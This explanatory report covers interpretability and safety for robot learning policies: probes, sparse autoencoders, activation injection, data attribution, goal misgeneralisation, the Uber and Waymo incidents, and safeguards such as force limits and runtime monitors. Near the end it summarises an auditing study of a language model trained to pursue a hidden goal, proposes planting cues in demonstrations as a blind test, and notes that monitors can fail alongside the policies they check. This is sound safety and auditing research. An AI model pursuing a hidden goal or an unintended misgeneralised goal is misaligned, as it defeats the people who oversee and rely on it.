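Probes are useful for comparing parts of a network. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues could identify the task's goal with 76% accuracy from the backbone and 63% from the action expert. In SmolVLA, probes recovered the physical state of the scene about 4.5 times as well from the action expert as from the backbone. These results suggest that the backbone mainly represents the goal and the action expert mainly represents the details of the movement, although the difference in π0.5 is modest.

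Even when a probe can read the category of prompt, the policy may not use it: π0.5 completed the task in 97% of 30 attempts when the instruction told it not to. To test for use, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activity:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The probe's score is then b for every input. If the robot moves differently, the policy was using something along that direction. If it moves the same way, the policy either does not use the information or can read it from other directions.

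### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers have labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without labels. Single numbers in a layer rarely have a clear meaning, because a network represents more quantities than the layer has numbers, and each number mixes parts of several quantities. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separate them with an autoencoder of this form:

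$$\hat x=c+\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,u_i,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i(x)$$

Here x is the layer's activity and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Each uᵢ is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and αᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is active. The constant c is the same for every input. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus λ times the total activity of the features.

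Suppose a layer has two numbers, c is zero, and the autoencoder has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity (3, 4) as three times the first feature plus four times the second, or as five times the third. The coefficients total 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the third feature alone. Over many inputs, training tends to produce a separate feature for each pattern that recurs often.

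The autoencoder outputs a list of active features without names. Usually a person names a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active and deciding what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues instead start with a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active and the feature is active in enough of the moments when the concept is true. The name then has to pass the same test on new recordings.

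The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how researchers prepare the activity. Swann and colleagues (2026) classed at most a tenth of a policy's features as general and found that most of the others were active in only a few episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the study hid general features by averaging the activity over all the tokens in a frame. Grant and colleagues found a similar problem when they averaged over the 50 action tokens in π0.5. When they replaced the policy's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, success was 3%, compared with 81% for an autoencoder that handled each token separately. The averaging autoencoder still explained over 95% of the variance in the activity it was trained on, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that an autoencoder keeps the information needed to control the arm.

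### Warning of a failure

Ahmed and colleagues use the named features to detect failures while the robot is working. At each step, the system records which features are active, how much of the time they have been active over three recent periods, and how often they have switched on and off. A model trained on successful and failed attempts combines these values into a score, and an alarm sounds if the score stays above a threshold for several frames.

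Because the score is a weighted sum, the system can also list the features that raised it. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the system reports a premature decision to close rather than a mistake about where the bowl is, a distinction that someone watching the arm could not make.

On π0.5, the method had an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had a 99.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen success. Using the same layer's full activity gave 0.988, so the features detected failures about as well, although Ahmed and colleagues report half as many false alarms with the features. The features' main advantage is that they help explain the alarm. The alarm learns from known failures, so it may miss a new kind. For example, if a policy smoothly picks up the wrong object, its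 features may resemble those of a success unless one of them distinguishes the two objects.

### Steering a policy, and breaking it

To check whether a policy uses a feature, researchers can hold it at a high value while the robot moves. Ahmed and colleagues did this in OpenVLA with features for 14 kinds of motion. For 12 of them, the arm made the corresponding motion in 92–100% of steps, up from 0–25%. Random features of the same size had no such effect. Häon and colleagues (2025) had already held individual units in OpenVLA and π0-FAST at fixed values, which changed how fast the robot moved and how high it lifted.

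Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, choose features by when they activate, without using a list of concepts. Their method reduces the path of the robot's hand to a few key points, groups similar moments from different rollouts, and looks for features that spike or change level at those moments. Editing single features chosen this way lowered OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, editing single features in the backbone had almost no effect, while edits in the action expert made the policy fail under nearly every scoring method used to rank the features. If almost any edit breaks a policy, the failure is weak evidence of what the edited feature represents. The method also misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

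Inserting an autoencoder can break a policy even when nobody edits a feature. Jin and colleagues replaced one layer's activity with its reconstruction and measured success on LIBERO:

| Part of the policy | Variance explained | Success without autoencoder | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68% | 0.2% |
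| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

OpenVLA chooses one of 256 intervals for each number that specifies a movement, so a small error can move the choice into another interval, and the errors accumulate. In failed attempts, the arm typically almost stopped. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to move again. π0.5 produces continuous movements, so small errors affect it less.

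To avoid this damage, Jin and colleagues add only the difference that an edit makes:

$$h'=h+D(z')-D(z)$$

Here z is the list of feature activities, z′ is the edited list, and D converts either list back into layer activity. If nobody changes a feature, z′ equals z and the original activity stays the same, including everything the autoencoder failed to capture. Grant and colleagues found that writing back this difference raised X-VLA's success rate with an averaging autoencoder from 3% to 100%, and that of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 from 2% to 82%.

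### Injecting one task's activity into another

Grant and colleagues also replaced activity on a much larger scale. They recorded a policy's internal activity while it successfully performed task A, then gave it the scene and instruction for task B and overwrote its activity with the recording at every step. If the activity represents a goal such as "pick up the soup", the policy might look for the soup in the new scene. If it represents a movement to a particular place, the arm should go to that place whatever is there.

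The researchers scored the result by using cosine similarity to compare the direction of the arm's actions with those from ordinary runs of tasks A and B. If the two similarities differed by at most 0.05, they counted the result as a tie and left it out of the main rate.

| Policy | Episodes | Followed task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
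| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% |

Ties made up 0.3% of the steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so X-VLA's high rate is based on fewer than half of its steps. As a control, the researchers injected random activity of the same size into π0.5. It then resembled task A more than task B 45.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

They repeated the experiment on a real arm, using a π0.5 model fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. When they told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected activity from block stacking, it stacked blocks in all 26 attempts. When they swapped the two tasks, it followed the injected task in 18 of 26 attempts. Without injection, it did not perform the other task in any of 49 attempts.

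The researchers then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the activity again. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to where the object had been in the recording and closed the gripper there, either on nothing or on another object that was in the way. When two blocks had changed places, the arm stacked them smoothly but with the colours in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's activity contains a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

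The way they injected the activity limits this conclusion. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers, and they overwrote the output of the last two at every action position. After that, only the final conversion into a movement remains, so the current camera image can no longer influence the action. According to the appendix, the actions match the recorded ones exactly if the policy also starts from the same random noise as in the recording. The injection is then equivalent to replaying the recorded movement, which would miss a moved object no matter how the policy had originally chosen its target.

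Without injection, the real arm reached for the moved object. The experiment therefore shows that the last layers contain a movement rather than a target still to be located, but not that the policy normally ignores where objects are. Evidence that policies ignore object positions comes from tests on unmodified policies, such as those in which the arm returned to an object's old place.

Weaker injections are somewhat more informative. With an equal mix of recorded and live activity, π0.5 followed task A in 34 of 35 simulated attempts, even though the live calculation still contributed. When only a quarter of the activity was recorded, it followed task A in 4 of 35 attempts, but its successes at task B still fell from 34 to 19.

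SmolVLA's rate of 52.1% is the average of two experiments. It followed task A in 78.6% of cases after injection into its action expert, and in 25.6% after injection into its backbone. Grant and colleagues attribute its resistance to the way the backbone and action expert alternate. However, they replaced the whole output of each chosen layer in π0.5 but only one component of it in SmolVLA, so the difference between the models may partly reflect a weaker intervention in SmolVLA.

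After an edit to the backbone, more of the later calculation still depends on the scene. Grant and colleagues gave policies no instruction and edited the backbone's activity at the positions where the instruction would normally be. In four of five architectures, these edits restored the choice of goal, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. This result is better evidence that a policy uses its representation of the goal, because the policy still has to work out the movement.

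### Two routes from instruction to arm

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain why some policies had repeated the scene's usual task, which they call a scene shortcut, while others had gone to where the named object had been during training, which they call an instruction shortcut. They blocked connections within the policies, which avoids copying in activity from another run.

To check whether the policies could locate the named object, they first measured how strongly the object's name attended to each patch of the image. In π0.5, attention to a moved object was 6.4 times the image's average. In OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. PaliGemma, the backbone shared by the three π policies, had followed moved objects before any robot training. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this ability before fine-tuning on LIBERO, whereas π0.5 kept it.

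Attention alone does not show what controls the arm, so the researchers masked two pathways separately. In the grounding pathway, information passes from the instruction to the image patches and then to the action calculation. In the direct pathway, it passes straight from the instruction to the action calculation. Masking a pathway sets its attention weights to zero and leaves the image, the instruction and the other pathway in place.

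The table shows what π0.5 did in 200 attempts per condition, after the requested object and another one had changed places:

| Pathway masked | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its training place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column leaves out reaches in two of the five tasks because the moved object stood at another task's usual place, so a shortcut could have led the arm there. The last column includes all five tasks, so completions can outnumber reaches. A repeat with 250 attempts per condition gave the same pattern. The arm reached the moved object 35 times without a mask, never with the grounding pathway masked, and 71 times with the direct pathway masked.

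π0.5 therefore did locate the moved object and used this information, but the direct pathway often overrode it. In the original scenes, with the direct pathway masked, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes lead to the same place there, so ordinary training gave the policy little reason to prefer one of them.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave the direct pathway the instruction for a different object and gave the image patches no instruction. In a scene where the task was to pick up orange juice, the gripper went to where the other object had been during training in all 50 attempts, compared with 30 when neither pathway received an instruction. This supports the idea that the direct pathway retrieves a remembered place. The pathways are not perfectly separated, because the representations of the instruction's words already include information from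 the image when the action calculation uses them.

In π0, neither mask produced any reaches to the moved object. π0 and π0.5 make mistakes that look much the same, but the two policies need different repairs because π0 has apparently lost the link between name and object, while π0.5 has the link but often fails to act on it.

### Why SmolVLA follows some scene cues

SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut in this study, but it never followed the misleading camera viewpoint in the backbone comparison by Gerigk and colleagues. In both cases, the training data would have let the policy choose the task without reading the instruction, so the availability of a shortcut alone cannot explain the difference.

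The cues were different, and the set of groceries on a table may be easier for SmolVLA to use than a change of viewpoint. The two teams also fine-tuned or obtained their versions of SmolVLA separately, and the viewpoint test involved only two tasks. When SmolVLA avoided the viewpoint shortcut, it usually still failed the instructed task in some other way.

Grant and colleagues' version of SmolVLA succeeded in 89% of attempts on LIBERO-Object when given the correct instruction, but in none of 500 attempts when the instruction was empty. The policy may need a familiar-looking instruction to act at all, even if the object named has little influence on where the arm goes. Swapping both the viewpoints and the requested objects in tests of a single trained version would show whether the type of cue makes the difference.

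### Correcting the balance

Zhang and colleagues turned their masks into a correction for π0.5 that requires no retraining. At each step in generating a movement, the policy predicts a direction of change v. The correction calculates it again with each pathway masked and combines the results:

$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no grounding}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct}}$$

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

The first line measures each pathway's contribution. The second adds a = 5 times the grounding pathway's contribution and subtracts b = 1 times the direct pathway's. In an invented example, positive values move the arm toward the object's new place and negative values toward its old one. If v is −0.2, masking the grounding pathway gives −0.3, and masking the direct pathway gives 0.2, then v_g is 0.1 and v_d is −0.4. The corrected value is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the arm now moves toward the object.

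The first two rows show results with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO:

| Test | π0.5 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, reached the object | 22.0% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO-Object, task success | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| Original LIBERO, task success | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus with altered layouts, task success | 85.8% | 82.5% |

The researchers chose a and b using a set of development tasks that overlapped with the test. Reaches still rose from 18% to 43% on attempts that shared no task or starting state with that set. The correction made each calculation take about 1.5 times as long.

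The correction can only strengthen information that is already there. π0.5's attention did not single out the barbecue sauce, and the correction did not help with it. When targets in LIBERO-Goal had moved more than 30 centimetres, the correction raised reaches from 24% to 50%, but success only from 6% to 13%. An earlier method strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, which can backfire because it also strengthens the shortcut. With that method, reaches to the moved soup fell from 21 in 50 attempts to 5 in 50.

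### Tracing a behaviour to demonstrations

Data attribution takes a trained policy, its demonstrations and a measurable behaviour, and gives each demonstration a score for how much it contributed. The most direct method is to remove one demonstration, retrain and compare, but nobody can afford this for thousands of recordings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics that avoids the retraining. If θ is the trained parameter setting and f(θ) is the behaviour, removing example z from n examples changes f by approximately

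$$\Delta f\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

L(z, θ) is the loss on the example, and its gradient ∇L measures how that loss changes with each parameter. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss. The more sharply the average loss curves in a given direction, the less a single example can shift the parameters that way. ∇f measures how the behaviour changes with each parameter.

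Suppose a policy always reaches to the same position θ, and its loss on a demonstration that ends at x is ½(θ − x)². Four demonstrations end at 0 centimetres and one at 10, so training gives θ = 2. For the fifth demonstration, ∇L is 2 − 10 = −8, while H and ∇f are both 1. The formula predicts that removing this demonstration changes θ by −8/5 = −1.6. Retraining without it would change θ by −2. The estimate improves when each example is a smaller part of the data.

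For a network with 3 billion parameters, H would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a well-defined minimum, which is rarely true of large networks. The scores describe one trained network, and the same network retrained with another random seed might learn a different rule.

Robot developers usually care about success, which depends on a whole sequence of actions. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate each demonstration's influence on the policy's expected result from a set of rollouts. The required gradient has a standard form in reinforcement learning:

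$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\Big]$$

J is the expected result and R is the result of one rollout, for example 1 for success and −1 for failure. With J as the behaviour f, a demonstration counts as helpful if training on it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and as harmful if it made those in failed rollouts more likely. The researchers removed harmful demonstrations and used the same scores to choose among newly collected ones. They report state-of-the-art results on the simulated benchmark RoboMimic from policies trained on less than a third of the data. They also report that, on real robots, the method helped select more robust strategies and isolate spurious correlations.

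Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, had a different aim, which was to choose recordings from a large existing pool to supplement a small set for a new task. Their method builds on datamodels, which approximate a policy's performance as a sum of contributions from the recordings in its training set S:

$$\text{performance}(S)\approx w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

Recordings with large positive weights are the ones to add. To avoid running a robot for every candidate set, the researchers measured the policy's error in predicting demonstrations of the new task instead of its success rate. They tested the method on more than 60 simulated and real tasks, some using data selected from Open X-Embodiment, and report higher success rates than with earlier selection methods. However, a policy that brakes when it sees its own brake light can predict a driver's actions very well and still drive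 badly. If the demonstrations of the new task contain a shortcut like this, choosing recordings by prediction error could favour those that reinforce it.

### Finding a rule that nobody suspected

Researchers using most of these tools begin with something they already suspect. A probe needs a label, and the failure alarm uses a list of concepts that its developers fixed in advance. Before Zhang and colleagues masked the pathways, researchers already knew from behavioural tests that robot arms return to the old places of moved objects. The masking did reveal that π0.5 had located the object, which behaviour had not shown. This helped explain how the policy produces a known mistake, but it did not identify a new cue.

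Unlabelled autoencoder features are better for finding things nobody thought to look for. In the blue sleeve example, a feature might be active whenever the sleeve is visible, and someone looking through the images that activate it most could notice. But an autoencoder for one layer of OpenVLA has 32,768 features to look through. Policies also spread concepts over several features, so one that seems unimportant on its own may belong to an important group. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, depending on the policy.

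Attribution can point to recordings that nobody had reason to examine, and a person may then see that they all show the blue sleeve. But the scores do not show which property of a recording mattered. Attribution also cannot score missing recordings, and in the invented example of the sponge and the cup, the demonstrations that would separate the two rules are missing.

A blind test could measure how well the tools work when their users have no prior suspicion about what the model learned. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports such a test on a language model trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three of four teams identified the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. In a robot version, one team would plant an irrelevant cue in the demonstrations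 and other teams would try to identify it. Some would have access to the policy's internals and data, and others only to rollouts. A crossed test could then check each answer.

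## How an unknown learned rule leads to physical harm, and what limits it

A wrong rule can stay in a policy for years without hurting anyone, because an injury usually requires several things at once. The robot meets an unusual scene in which the wrong rule and the intended rule call for different actions, and the policy follows the wrong rule without signaling any uncertainty. The movement is fast or forceful enough to hurt someone, or it involves something dangerous, such as a knife or a medicine, and nobody steps in before the movement ends.

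A person may have very little time to step in. π0 can move a robot for 0.8 seconds before it receives new camera images. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, and anyone who sees the mistake still has to reach a stop button. However, a safeguard that removes any one of these conditions can prevent the injury, and some safeguards work even if nobody knows which rule the policy has learned.

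### Fumbling and competent mistakes

In an unfamiliar scene, a policy may lose its skill and drop things or grasp at nothing. It may also keep its skill and do the wrong task, like the policies that went for a Coke can when told to move a spoon. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend.

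Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to ignore it and carry on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much less common. The experiment does not show that the agent represented a goal internally, because learned reactions that moved the character to the right would have produced the same behavior.

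Fumbling can also hurt people, for example if a robot drops a pan of boiling water. But it is easier to notice, and it lowers the success rate in ordinary tests. When a robot competently does the wrong thing, it appears to be working normally until someone sees what it is doing.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

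| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
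| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. When a class lasted a little longer, the software predicted typical behaviour for that class, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane.

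By the time the system determined that she was in the car's path, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system was also not designed to brake fully just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. Volvo's factory-installed system for avoiding pedestrians was inactive during Uber's tests. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

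The car had detected her early enough to stop. Based on the NTSB's figures, it was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. At the speed it was then travelling, it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on braking, if the brakes responded without delay. A rule to brake for anything moving towards the car's lane, however it was classified, could have prevented the collision.

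Engineers had programmed the one-second delay, the braking limits and the rule that discarded earlier positions. Software classified objects by combining data from laser ranging (lidar), radar and cameras. According to the NTSB, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and it was not designed to account for people who do that. The case shows how later steps can turn an unstable classification into a fatal decision. It is not a clear example of shortcut learning, because the timeline gives the labels but not the features that any learned part of the classifier used to produce them.

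After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when that can only make a crash less severe. The NTSB also found problems beyond the software, as METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) indicates. According to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*, Uber had cut the number of operators per car to one less than five months before the crash.

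### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

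Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such problem until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on.

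The cars drove smoothly but put the wrong aim first, which resembles goal misgeneralisation. However, engineers had written the aim of not blocking buses into the software, and a change elsewhere in the software made that aim override the duty to wait. Waymo's report does not state whether the new prediction method was learned, what data it used, or why it misjudged these scenes.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October after noticing such events had become more frequent. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for the bus took priority. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo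 said the updates were in place.

A later incident had a different immediate cause, a mistake by a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. This preliminary account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

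On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the software update was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The causes of most of the later incidents are still unknown. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

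### Little evidence about other robots

There is little public evidence about injuries from learned policies in robot arms and humanoids, so nobody can give a reliable rate for 2025 or 2026. Developers of driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA. US employers must report serious workplace injuries, but those reports need not state whether a learned policy was controlling the machine. Few people have been exposed to these robots so far, which also limits the evidence. Safety regulations generally require people to keep away from robots in industrial settings, according to a Deccan Herald profile of Rodney Brooks.

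The same article describes a lawsuit by the former head of product safety at Figure, a humanoid robot company. He claims the company fired him after he tried to introduce strict safety guidelines. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. The dispute is not evidence that a learned rule has injured anyone.

Even a documented injury may reveal little about the learned rule behind it. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA recorded minor injuries and opened an investigation. A child can run into the road too late for any driver to stop, so investigators would need to know when the car could first have detected the child and how it responded.

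### Why Brooks keeps away from walking robots

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot because of how such robots keep their balance. People walk with springy muscles and tendons that store energy and release it at the next step, whereas current humanoids have stiff structures and powerful electric motors. When a robot starts to tip over, its motors put a lot of energy into moving its legs. The legs lose that energy by pushing against the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, they may swing freely and hit anything nearby.

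The danger from a humanoid robot rises quickly with its size, so people who feel safe next to a half-size one may not be safe next to a full-size one. Doubling every dimension multiplies the volume and mass by 2³ = 8, so a limb moving at the same speed carries eight times as much energy. The centre of mass is also twice as high, so a fall releases about 16 times as much. A 15-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.45 metres above the floor can release about 66 joules in a fall, and a 120-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres can release about 1,060.

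A reader of the essay suggested cutting the power as soon as the robot detects a fall. Brooks answered that the limbs would still carry energy, "like an axe falling on you". He also recalled standing far too close to a Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, when it fell over. A commenter for Agility replied that companies can keep the robot physically separate from workers for now, and described a 24-month plan to make it safe enough to work outside an enclosure.

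The need to balance makes it harder to protect people from a walking robot's mistakes. An arm bolted to a table can usually stop where it is, but a walking robot that loses power when stopped may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A robot can also fall without having learned any wrong rule.

### Limits on force and speed

A separate controller can limit how fast a robot moves and how hard it pushes, whatever the policy requests. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, treats a collision as a moving mass that compresses a spring. The spring stands for the part of the body that the robot hits:

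$$F=v\sqrt{\mu k},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_{\text{person}}}+\frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}$$

Here F is the peak force, v is the robot's speed relative to the person, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the two masses are those that effectively take part in the collision. The formula comes from setting the energy of motion, ½μv², equal to the energy stored in the spring, F²/(2k).

Suppose a robot arm with an effective mass of 7 kilograms could hit a person's chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the force must stay below 280 newtons, the arm can move at up to 0.73 metres per second. Carrying a 5-kilogram object lowers this limit to 0.58 metres per second. Engineers can do this calculation without knowing why the policy might move the arm towards the person.

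The force limit has to account for what the robot is holding. A force of 50 newtons spread over 50 square centimetres of a padded surface exerts a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre. On a section of blade 10 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide, the same force exerts 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. If the policy can pick up a knife by mistake, a force limit chosen for an empty gripper does not protect people from the blade.

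Force limits also don't prevent harm that requires no force. Suppose a care robot has learned to hand over the box on the left, because the correct medicine was there in its demonstrations. It could give someone the wrong medicine while moving slowly and gently. A barcode reader could check the box against the prescription before the gripper releases it, even if nobody knew the robot had learned this rule. However, someone would have to anticipate the danger of a wrong medicine and install the reader. A robot that can do hundreds of household tasks can also leave a stove on or put metal in a microwave, and each danger needs its own check.

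Physical limits can also make a robot less useful. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, sold robots safe enough to work beside people. Industry observers quoted in Deccan Herald say the robots' safety mechanisms made them less precise, which hurt sales. Brooks blames the unfamiliar design instead.

### Stopping before contact

Robots can also stop before anyone comes within reach. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a controller slows or stops the robot if that distance is too small. Leaving out allowances for measurement errors, the required distance is

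$$S=v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+d_s$$

where v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and d_s is how far it moves while stopping. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, the robot has to start reacting when they are still 0.89 metres apart.

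A scanner of this kind does not need to recognise people, because the robot stops for a person, a trolley or a cardboard box. Unlike the system in Tempe, it does not classify objects, so it cannot misclassify them. However, the robot makes many unnecessary stops, and the scanner cannot protect someone the robot has to touch. Brooks points out that humanoids in home care would have to help people stand, wash and get out of bed, so they would often be within centimetres of the people they could injure.

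### Restricting where a robot works

Developers can also limit a robot to conditions in which its learned rules have worked. The policy may still contain a shortcut, but the robot is less likely to encounter scenes where that shortcut fails.

In 2026, Waymo used such restrictions to reduce the danger from two other faults before it had permanent repairs. Its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened the limits on the weather its cars could drive in and updated their maps. The cars could also enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to a separate NHTSA recall notice.

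A restriction helps only if it covers the factor that matters. Uber had limited its test cars to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but it had set no limit on lighting. The crash in Tempe happened on a mapped route, on a dry road and at less than 45 miles per hour, so the car was within every limit.

### Monitors that watch the policy

A runtime monitor checks the robot while it works and can slow it, stop it or hand control to a simpler system. Some monitors only enforce fixed boundaries, for example by stopping an arm that is about to leave its work area. Others, including alarms based on a policy's internal features, estimate whether the policy is likely to make a mistake.

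In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), members of the committee behind the National Academies report argue that machines need such protection because their learned parts will make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car should slow down and collect more data when its uncertainty is high. This requires an uncertainty estimate that rises when the system is wrong. But the estimate may be just as low for a policy that follows a shortcut as for one that follows the intended rule, because the shortcut also gave the right answer throughout training.

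Conformal prediction, which the National Academies describe, gives a more formal guarantee. Developers collect labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and find a threshold q such that the classifier gave the correct label a probability of at least q in about 99% of them. In use, the system outputs every label whose probability is at least q:

$$C(x)=\{\,y: p(y\mid x)\ge q\,\}$$

If new scenes come from the same source as the examples, this set contains the correct label about 99% of the time. A robot could stop whenever the set includes "person", even if another label is more likely.

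The guarantee holds on average over all scenes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 scenes show a person pushing a bicycle at night. If "person" is missing from the set in all ten, this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the system can still meet its 99% target. Thomas Dietterich, one of the committee members, says in Frueh's article that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

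A monitor that must recognise people can thus fail in the same way as the policy it checks, especially if both learned from similar images. Detecting unfamiliar scenes does not fully solve the problem either. The National Academies note that it is hard to anticipate how something new may appear. A detector may also miss a new combination of objects and viewpoints because each of them is familiar.

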